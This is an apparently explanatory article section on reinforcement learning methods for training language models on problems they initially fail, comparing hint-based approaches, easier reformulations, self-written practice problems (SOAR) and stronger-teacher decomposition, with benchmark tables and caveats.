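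Agrawal and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model gets little credit for merely following a hint. But it also removes much of the hint's benefit, since with exact weights the average update equals ∇p, the same tiny gradient as without hints. They reply that failures still provide an update, but as the section on wrong attempts showed, updates from failures nearly cancel out on average when the pass rate is close to zero. In practice, they weight each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios over the whole attempt. Most tokens in a successful attempt then keep nearly all of their weight, so the update is large enough to learn from, though it is no longer exactly the one they derive.

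They tested the method and their own versions of earlier methods on 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B model | 3B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

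Off-Context GRPO did best at every model size. With the two smaller models, PrefixRL and another hint method called BREAD fell below plain GRPO, and POPE was barely ahead of it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models have trouble transferring what they learn from hinted problems to unhinted ones. But they trained each small model only once per method, and Beliaev found instead that the smallest model gained the most from hints.

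The results on the hard training problems are less favourable to the correction. The 3B model's accuracy on them without hints was 1.0% with GRPO, 1.3% with Off-Context GRPO and 6.1% with POPE. The correction seems to have removed most of what the hints taught the model about these problems, as the calculation above suggests. Off-Context GRPO's higher benchmark average came almost entirely from one of the three tests, a set of Chinese university entrance questions.

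Papers also disagree about whether this kind of correction is safe. Scaf-GRPO reports that the same ratio destabilised training, but Agrawal and colleagues used it successfully, and LTE, the method that lists earlier wrong answers, uses a similar correction. The outcome probably depends on implementation details.

### The same question in an easier format

A trainer who has only the final answer can still make a problem easier by changing how the question is asked. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) puts each hard problem into four formats: multiple choice with four options, multiple choice with ten, a version that shows part of the answer (such as "4 _ 8" for 408), and the original question. A problem moves on to the next format when the model gets at least half of its attempts right. Even in the multiple-choice formats, the model has to write out the answer, not just the letter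 of an option.

The easier formats make lucky guesses much more common. On problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 33.8% right with four options, where random guessing would get 25%. If it really solved a share s of the problems and guessed on the rest, then

s + (1 − s) / 4 = 0.338,

which gives s = 0.12. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the rewarded attempts were guesses. The later formats limit the damage, since a model that only guesses will get stuck at the stage with ten options.

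Training still transferred to the original format. The table gives accuracy on hard problems that were never solved in 64 attempts, and average accuracy over six benchmarks that include those problems.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: hard problems | Six-test average | Llama-3.2-3B: hard problems | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GRPO | 6.4% | 33.9% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
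| Cog-DRIFT | 10.1% | 40.9% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

As with POPE, plain GRPO made progress on "unsolved" problems with a Qwen model, but it made none with Llama, so a trainer can't rely on it. Chen and colleagues suggest the difference may come from occasional lucky successes or from the tendency of Qwen models to improve even with uninformative rewards. GRPO on the hard problems also lowered both models' average scores over the six tests.

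### Where hints stop helping

POPE needs a correct written solution, and difficult problems are the least likely to have one. PrefixRL can do without one only if the model eventually succeeds by itself, and Cog-DRIFT still needs the answer. None of these methods can start on a problem that nobody has solved, but the model can still practise on new, easier problems, including ones it writes itself.

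Hints also make errors in the training set more harmful. Chen and colleagues began with 8,922 problems that Qwen had failed 64 times. GPT-5.4 classified only 5,922 of them as complete and answerable, and its majority answer matched the reference on just 958. Some of the other references may be right, with problems that were too hard for GPT-5.4. Even so, training on the 958 instead of the full set raised Llama's score on MATH-500 from 24.2% to 32.2%. Without a hint, a wrong reference answer that the model never reaches only wastes attempts. But if the written solution to 17 × 24 drops the carry and ends in 308, a hint taken from it could lead the model to 308, and the verifier would reward the mistake.

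A model can also come to depend on hints. POPE tries to prevent this by using unhinted copies for half of its training, and AdaPrefix-GRPO does so by withdrawing the hints at the end. In the experiment with the changed instruction, performance with hints rose while performance without them suffered, so a trainer should measure progress without hints.

A hint helps only if the model can use it to finish the solution. If a solution opens with a theorem that the model has never learned, even a long hint may not help. Qu and colleagues accept that such problems may require training on the solution itself, despite the damage that imitation did in their experiments. They leave open how to turn a written solution into text that a model can learn from without just memorising it.

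## SOAR: the model writes easier problems for itself

SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), which Sundaram and colleagues introduced in January 2026, needs only the final answers to the hard problems, whereas POPE needs part of a written solution to each one. The model writes easier problems for itself, and training favours the kinds that lead to progress on the hard ones. A model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule.

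SOAR uses two copies of the same model. The teacher writes questions with answers, and the student trains on them. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on real hard problems, which the teacher never sees.

In the experiments, both copies were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The hard problems came from three collections of competition mathematics (MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench), and the model had failed each problem in all 128 attempts. Half of each set was for training and half for testing, which gave 360 test problems from MATH, 714 from HARP and 158 from OlympiadBench. Attempts were limited to 1,024 tokens, so some problems may have looked hard only because the model ran out of space.

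### The two loops

The outer loop trains the teacher, and each of its steps contains several short training runs for the student (the inner loop).

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers. Its prompt is always the same and lists only broad topics, such as algebra and geometry. A program replaces any output in the wrong format and divides the questions into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the current student train on each set by reinforcement learning. They make ten updates with eight questions each, which is just over one pass through the set.
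3. Each trained student answers 64 problems from the training half of the hard set. The reward for a set of questions is the average gain in accuracy of its four students over the current student.
4. The program updates the teacher, giving all 64 questions in a set the same reward.
5. The program then discards the trained students, unless the average reward over the last three steps is above 0.01. In that case, it takes the best set and promotes the student with the median gain on it, which becomes the new current student. It also stores the set.

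Both loops use the leave-one-out baseline described in the section on GRPO. Suppose the four sets raise accuracy by 3, 1, 0 and 0 points. The first set's advantage is 3 minus the average of the other three, or +2.67, so the teacher becomes more likely to write questions like those in the first set. The remaining advantages are 0, −1.33 and −1.33.

The threshold of 0.01 is low, equal to an average gain of 0.64 problems out of 64, which is why SOAR averages over so many students. In one run on HARP, the reward fluctuated for 18 steps, then rose until the first promotion at about step 27. It then fell because the teacher had to improve a better student, and the next promotion came at about step 86. No run had more than four promotions, so the stored questions numbered between 128 and 256.

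SOAR still needs some successes on the hard problems. If none of the 16 students solved any more of them than before, all four sets would get the same reward and the teacher would learn nothing. The method works because it measures progress over many hard problems, a few of which have pass rates just above zero.

### What the questions added

Sundaram and colleagues tested the stored questions by training new copies of the original model on them together with the hard training problems. The table compares the results with those from other training sets, which also included the hard problems. SOAR has two OlympiadBench figures, one for questions developed on MATH and one for questions developed on HARP.

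| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@1 | HARP, pass@32 | OlympiadBench, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| The same, four times the attempts | 1.4% | 12.4% | – | – | – |
| SOAR's stored questions | 1.7% | 18.9% | 0.7% | 12.3% | 10.6%, 12.0% |
| New questions from SOAR's teachers | 1.6% | 19.1% | 0.5% | 11.2% | 9.0%, 11.1% |
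| Teachers with an internal reward | 1.0% | 14.1% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 128 real MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 0.6% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| 6,750 real MATH problems | 2.7% | 22.0% | 1.7% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

The untrained model solved some of the problems because new attempts can succeed where 128 earlier ones failed. On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues show that such results are unsurprising if every pass rate was equally likely before those 128 attempts. But under that assumption pass@32 would be about 20%, so the problems were harder than it implies.

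Training with SOAR's stored questions doubled pass@32 on MATH compared with training directly on the hard problems. The model solved about 68 of the 360 test problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from about 35. On HARP, pass@32 rose by half. Sundaram and colleagues also report a fourfold gain in pass@1 on MATH, though the figures in the table give a factor of 3.4, and more than 98% of single attempts still failed.

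The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teachers. The gain was about six to eight problems out of 158, and repeated runs varied by about four or five.

The stored questions came only from runs with several promotions, which could have inflated the result. But new questions from four teachers per collection, including some from less successful runs, did about as well. The promoted students, which had trained only on self-written questions, reached 18.1% on MATH and 11.8% on HARP. Most of the gain in pass@32 therefore came before the model trained on any hard problem.

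All these tests used problems that the original model had always failed, so the scores would not show whether training made the model worse at problems it could already solve.

### Comparison with direct training and real problems

Direct training on the hard problems barely helped, and longer training made the results worse. Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem raised pass@1 on MATH to 1.4%, close to SOAR's 1.7%. Pass@32 rose only to 12.4% and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that more computation for direct training can't replace SOAR, but SOAR used far more than four times the computation of an ordinary run, and they didn't test direct training with that much.

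Real MATH problems worked better than self-written ones. Adding 128 of them gave a pass@32 of 21.8% on the hard MATH set, without training a teacher. SOAR's questions produced about three-quarters of the gain from the full MATH training set on that test, and about half on HARP. They did better than 128 real HARP problems, which reached 8.7% on HARP's hard set. The MATH problems may have had an unfair advantage, because the model had probably seen some of them before. It solved 60% of MATH's official training problems but only 37% of its test problems.

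Qu and colleagues found that unrelated easy problems slowed learning on hard ones, but their model was already improving when trained on the hard problems alone. The Llama model was hardly improving, so it had more to gain from practice on easier problems.

### Rewards that ignore the hard problems

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers with a common internal reward that doesn't use the hard problems. For each question, the student makes 32 attempts. If a share s of them match the teacher's answer, the reward is

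1 − s, or 0 if s = 0.

This reward is highest (0.97) for a question on which only one attempt in 32 matches, and it falls to 0.5 when half of them do, although it is meant to favour questions of moderate difficulty. The comparison therefore tests only one internal reward, and a formula that peaks when half the attempts match might do better.

Two of the three teachers trained this way wrote useful questions, but the third teacher's students made almost no progress on any of the three collections. The questions also became much less varied, as answers do when a model trains on its own votes. On OlympiadBench, these teachers did as well on average as the SOAR teachers trained on MATH, so SOAR's advantage is clearest on the problems it trained for.

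Questions from an untrained teacher sometimes worked as well as SOAR's, but their results on MATH were less consistent. Training seems mainly to make the teacher write good questions more reliably. It didn't make the teacher better at solving the hard problems, so writing useful exercises appears to be a partly separate skill.

### Why questions with wrong answers can still help

Most of SOAR's stored questions had wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge samples of about 380 questions from each source. A question counts as well-posed if it is complete and solvable. The variety score is roughly the number of distinct kinds of question in a set of 128.

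| Source of questions | Well-posed | Correct answer | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Teachers with an internal reward | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| SOAR's teachers | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0–34.7 |
| SOAR's stored questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

The internally rewarded teachers gave far more correct answers, but their students learned less. Sundaram and colleagues infer that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers. The evidence is indirect because the sources differ in several ways at once. The study did not test the inference directly by training students on the same questions with corrected answers.

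Wrong answers may do little damage partly because the student rarely reproduces them. Suppose the teacher asks for 17 × 24 and gives the answer as 409. If none of the student's 32 attempts ends in 409, they all count as wrong, and the ones that reached 408 aren't penalized relative to the rest. The scoring gives a little credit for any answer in the required format, so the student may still learn to finish its solutions properly. Direct training on the hard problems used the same scoring, so this credit alone can't explain SOAR's advantage.

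The questions with correct answers can then do most of the teaching. Without division by the standard deviation, a question's influence is roughly proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the share of attempts that match the given answer. Suppose 20 questions have correct answers that the student matches 30% of the time, and 40 have wrong answers that it matches 2% of the time. The total influence is

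20 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 4.2 for the correct answers, and

40 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.8 for the wrong ones.

The correct answers account for about 84% of the influence, although they belong to only a third of the questions.

A well-posed question can also give useful practice when the student matches the teacher's wrong answer. In a quarter of the stored questions, the judge found sound logic but a mistake in the calculation. If the teacher gives 308 for 17 × 24, an attempt that ends in 308 probably splits the product correctly into 340 and 68, then drops the carry when adding them. The update reinforces the correct steps along with the error. An ambiguous question may have no sound method to practise.

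SOAR also selects against harmful errors. If a set's wrong answers make the student worse on the real problems, the set earns a lower reward and the teacher becomes less likely to write similar sets. An internal reward lacks this check because it doesn't measure the student's performance on those problems.

### When wrong answers do harm

Wrong answers become harmful when the student often gives them too. In the example above, if the student also matched the wrong answers 30% of the time, those answers would have two-thirds of the influence. This could easily happen, because the teacher and student start as the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes. Errors that differ from question to question partly cancel, as in the batches that Wilson and colleagues measured, but a consistent error, such as dropping a carry in every multiplication, would add up.

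The training method also matters. A model that learns by imitating the given answers learns from every wrong answer, including those it would never have produced. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. The model wrote questions, reasoning and answers about given topics, and the researchers replaced some of the answers with wrong ones.

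They compared imitation with self-distillation, which uses two copies of the model. The first copy sees only the question and writes an attempt. The second also sees the generated answer and reasoning. At each point in the attempt, training moves the first copy's probabilities for the next token towards the second copy's. A wrong answer therefore has less effect on training when it is less plausible under the second copy's probabilities.

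The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which the untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Answers replaced | Imitation | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

When half of the answers were replaced with wrong ones, imitation left the model worse than before training. Self-distillation still helped with three-quarters replaced, but it did no better than a version given no answer or reasoning (40.6%). The wrong answers apparently cancelled the benefit of the extra information but did no further damage. The model's own mistakes could do more harm, since the inserted answers may not have resembled them.

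### Letting a program supply the answer

Running a program gives the correct answer even when the model never finds it. In Schröder's experiment from the section on STaR, training Qwen3-4B on the actual outputs of programs it had written doubled its accuracy on new programs to 16.7%.

The first 300 programs raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Most of the gain came as the total grew to 900 and then 2,100. Schröder had also tried rewarding the model's own attempts instead of training on the correct outputs. In one series, this added only two to four correct answers on an 889-item exam. The series also differed in other ways, but the result fits the usual problem with rewards when nearly every attempt fails.

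That exam also shows that a test made only of earlier failures can be misleading. The model had failed every item when Schröder chose them, and the first round of training appeared to raise its score from 12 correct to about 115. On a fresh exam whose items were not chosen based on the model's failures, the same round made almost no difference. The model got better at items it had missed and worse at items it had answered correctly. SOAR's test problems have the same bias, though comparing different training methods on the same problems removes much of it.

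The method needs no stronger model and no human answers, but it works only where running something produces the answer. Another limitation is that the gain came when the model answered without written reasoning. With its reasoning mode on, the model already got at least 47.3% of the fresh exam right before this training.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines program execution with a stronger teacher, gpt-oss-120b. The teacher writes a coding problem based on an existing piece of code, and running the problem's reference program gives the expected outputs. A student attempts the problem 32 times, and the teacher receives the pass rate and some of the solutions. It then writes a harder version if the pass rate was above 65% or an easier one if it was zero, and repeats this for up to six turns. The teacher isn't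 trained, which avoids the part of SOAR that takes the most compute.

Adding 20,000 such problems to 25,000 real ones improved coding performance in three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B, training on the mixture also worked better than training on 81,000 real problems on most coding measures. However, the "student" that set the difficulty was gpt-oss-120b with less reasoning, so the problems didn't adapt to the models being trained.

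### Checking whether answers agree

When no program can supply the answer, the model can at least check its own answers for consistency. Sick and colleagues have the model solve each of its questions again without seeing the original answer, then solve a paraphrase of the question. They keep the question only if all the answers agree. A further filter removes questions on which several attempts by the student all match the given answer, since the student has little left to learn from them.

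When the model answered without reasoning, self-distillation without either filter raised its MMLU score from 37.5% to 42.7%. The agreement check brought it to 45.4% and the difficulty filter to 47.7%. With reasoning, the untrained model already scored 69.9% on MMLU, and training added only 1.2 points, though it added 8.2 on GSM8K.

This approach needs the least outside help of those here, just a list of topics. But agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If it usually drops the carry, it will answer 308 both for 17 × 24 and for the paraphrase "24 boxes of 17 apples", and the question will pass the agreement check. The difficulty filter would remove the question if the student gave 308 every time, so the mistakes that survive are those the model makes often but not always. Sick and colleagues didn't select problems that the model always failed, so their results don't show whether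 the method would help with those.

### Splitting hard problems with a stronger teacher

MagicBeanStalk, by Lu and colleagues, starts from the hard problems themselves. Several stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, try to solve each one, and the program keeps a solution that reaches the reference answer. A stronger model splits the problem into two or three easier parts, and may split those again. The program keeps a split only if seeing the solved parts helps some weaker model with the whole problem. The stronger model then writes new versions of the smallest parts and combines them into new problems with the same structure as the original. Finally, the program keeps the problems that the model in training solves in some but not all of its eight attempts.

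A preliminary experiment gives good evidence that easier problems can help a model solve hard ones. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had always failed and showed it one solved, easier problem that used some of the same steps. It then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%.

The full method produced usable problems from 74.7% of about 1,250 hard ones, while asking a stronger model for variations worked for 43.8%. Training on the full method's problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. The average reached 66.8% after training on the variations and 67.0% after training on the best existing problems.

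On the original hard problems, splitting was only slightly better than asking for variations. The model solved 25.0% of them at least once after training with the split problems and 23.2% after training with the variations, compared with 9.5% without training. Part of the benchmark gain came from using the available tokens better. The model trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and when the test limit doubled to 32,000, its lead over the untrained model shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5. It still led by 10.9 points on a small set of much harder problems.

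Even the stronger models produced some doubtful answers. When three other models checked the answers to 150 of the new problems, all three rejected 8% of the answers, and at least two confirmed 80%. MagicBeanStalk needs stronger models that can solve the hard problems, as well as reference answers to check their solutions against. It can't help a developer whose own model is the strongest available, unless a person or another tool provides the solutions.

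### What SOAR costs and requires

Each step of SOAR's outer loop trains 16 students, so a full run of 200 steps trains 3,200. A full run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 data-centre chips, or about 1,500 to 1,900 chip-hours, while training one new student on the finished questions took about 96 chip-hours. The compute for a full run would be easier to justify if the questions could be reused for many models, but the experiments used them to train only copies of the model that wrote them.

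Sundaram and colleagues tested a single model with three billion parameters. A larger model might write better questions and give more correct answers, but each of its students would also take more compute to train. The loop is also sensitive to its design. When the teacher wrote the question and answer in separate steps, no run got past one promotion, and pass@32 on MATH stayed between about 8% and 11%. When the teacher's prompt included example questions, the teacher often just copied them.

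SOAR also needs real hard problems with reliable answers, because the teacher's reward depends on them. For training, it had 359 such problems from MATH and 714 from HARP. A wrong reference answer would reward the teacher for questions that lead the student to the same mistake. If the target were a single unsolved problem, every set of questions would earn zero until a student solved it, even if its solutions could be checked.
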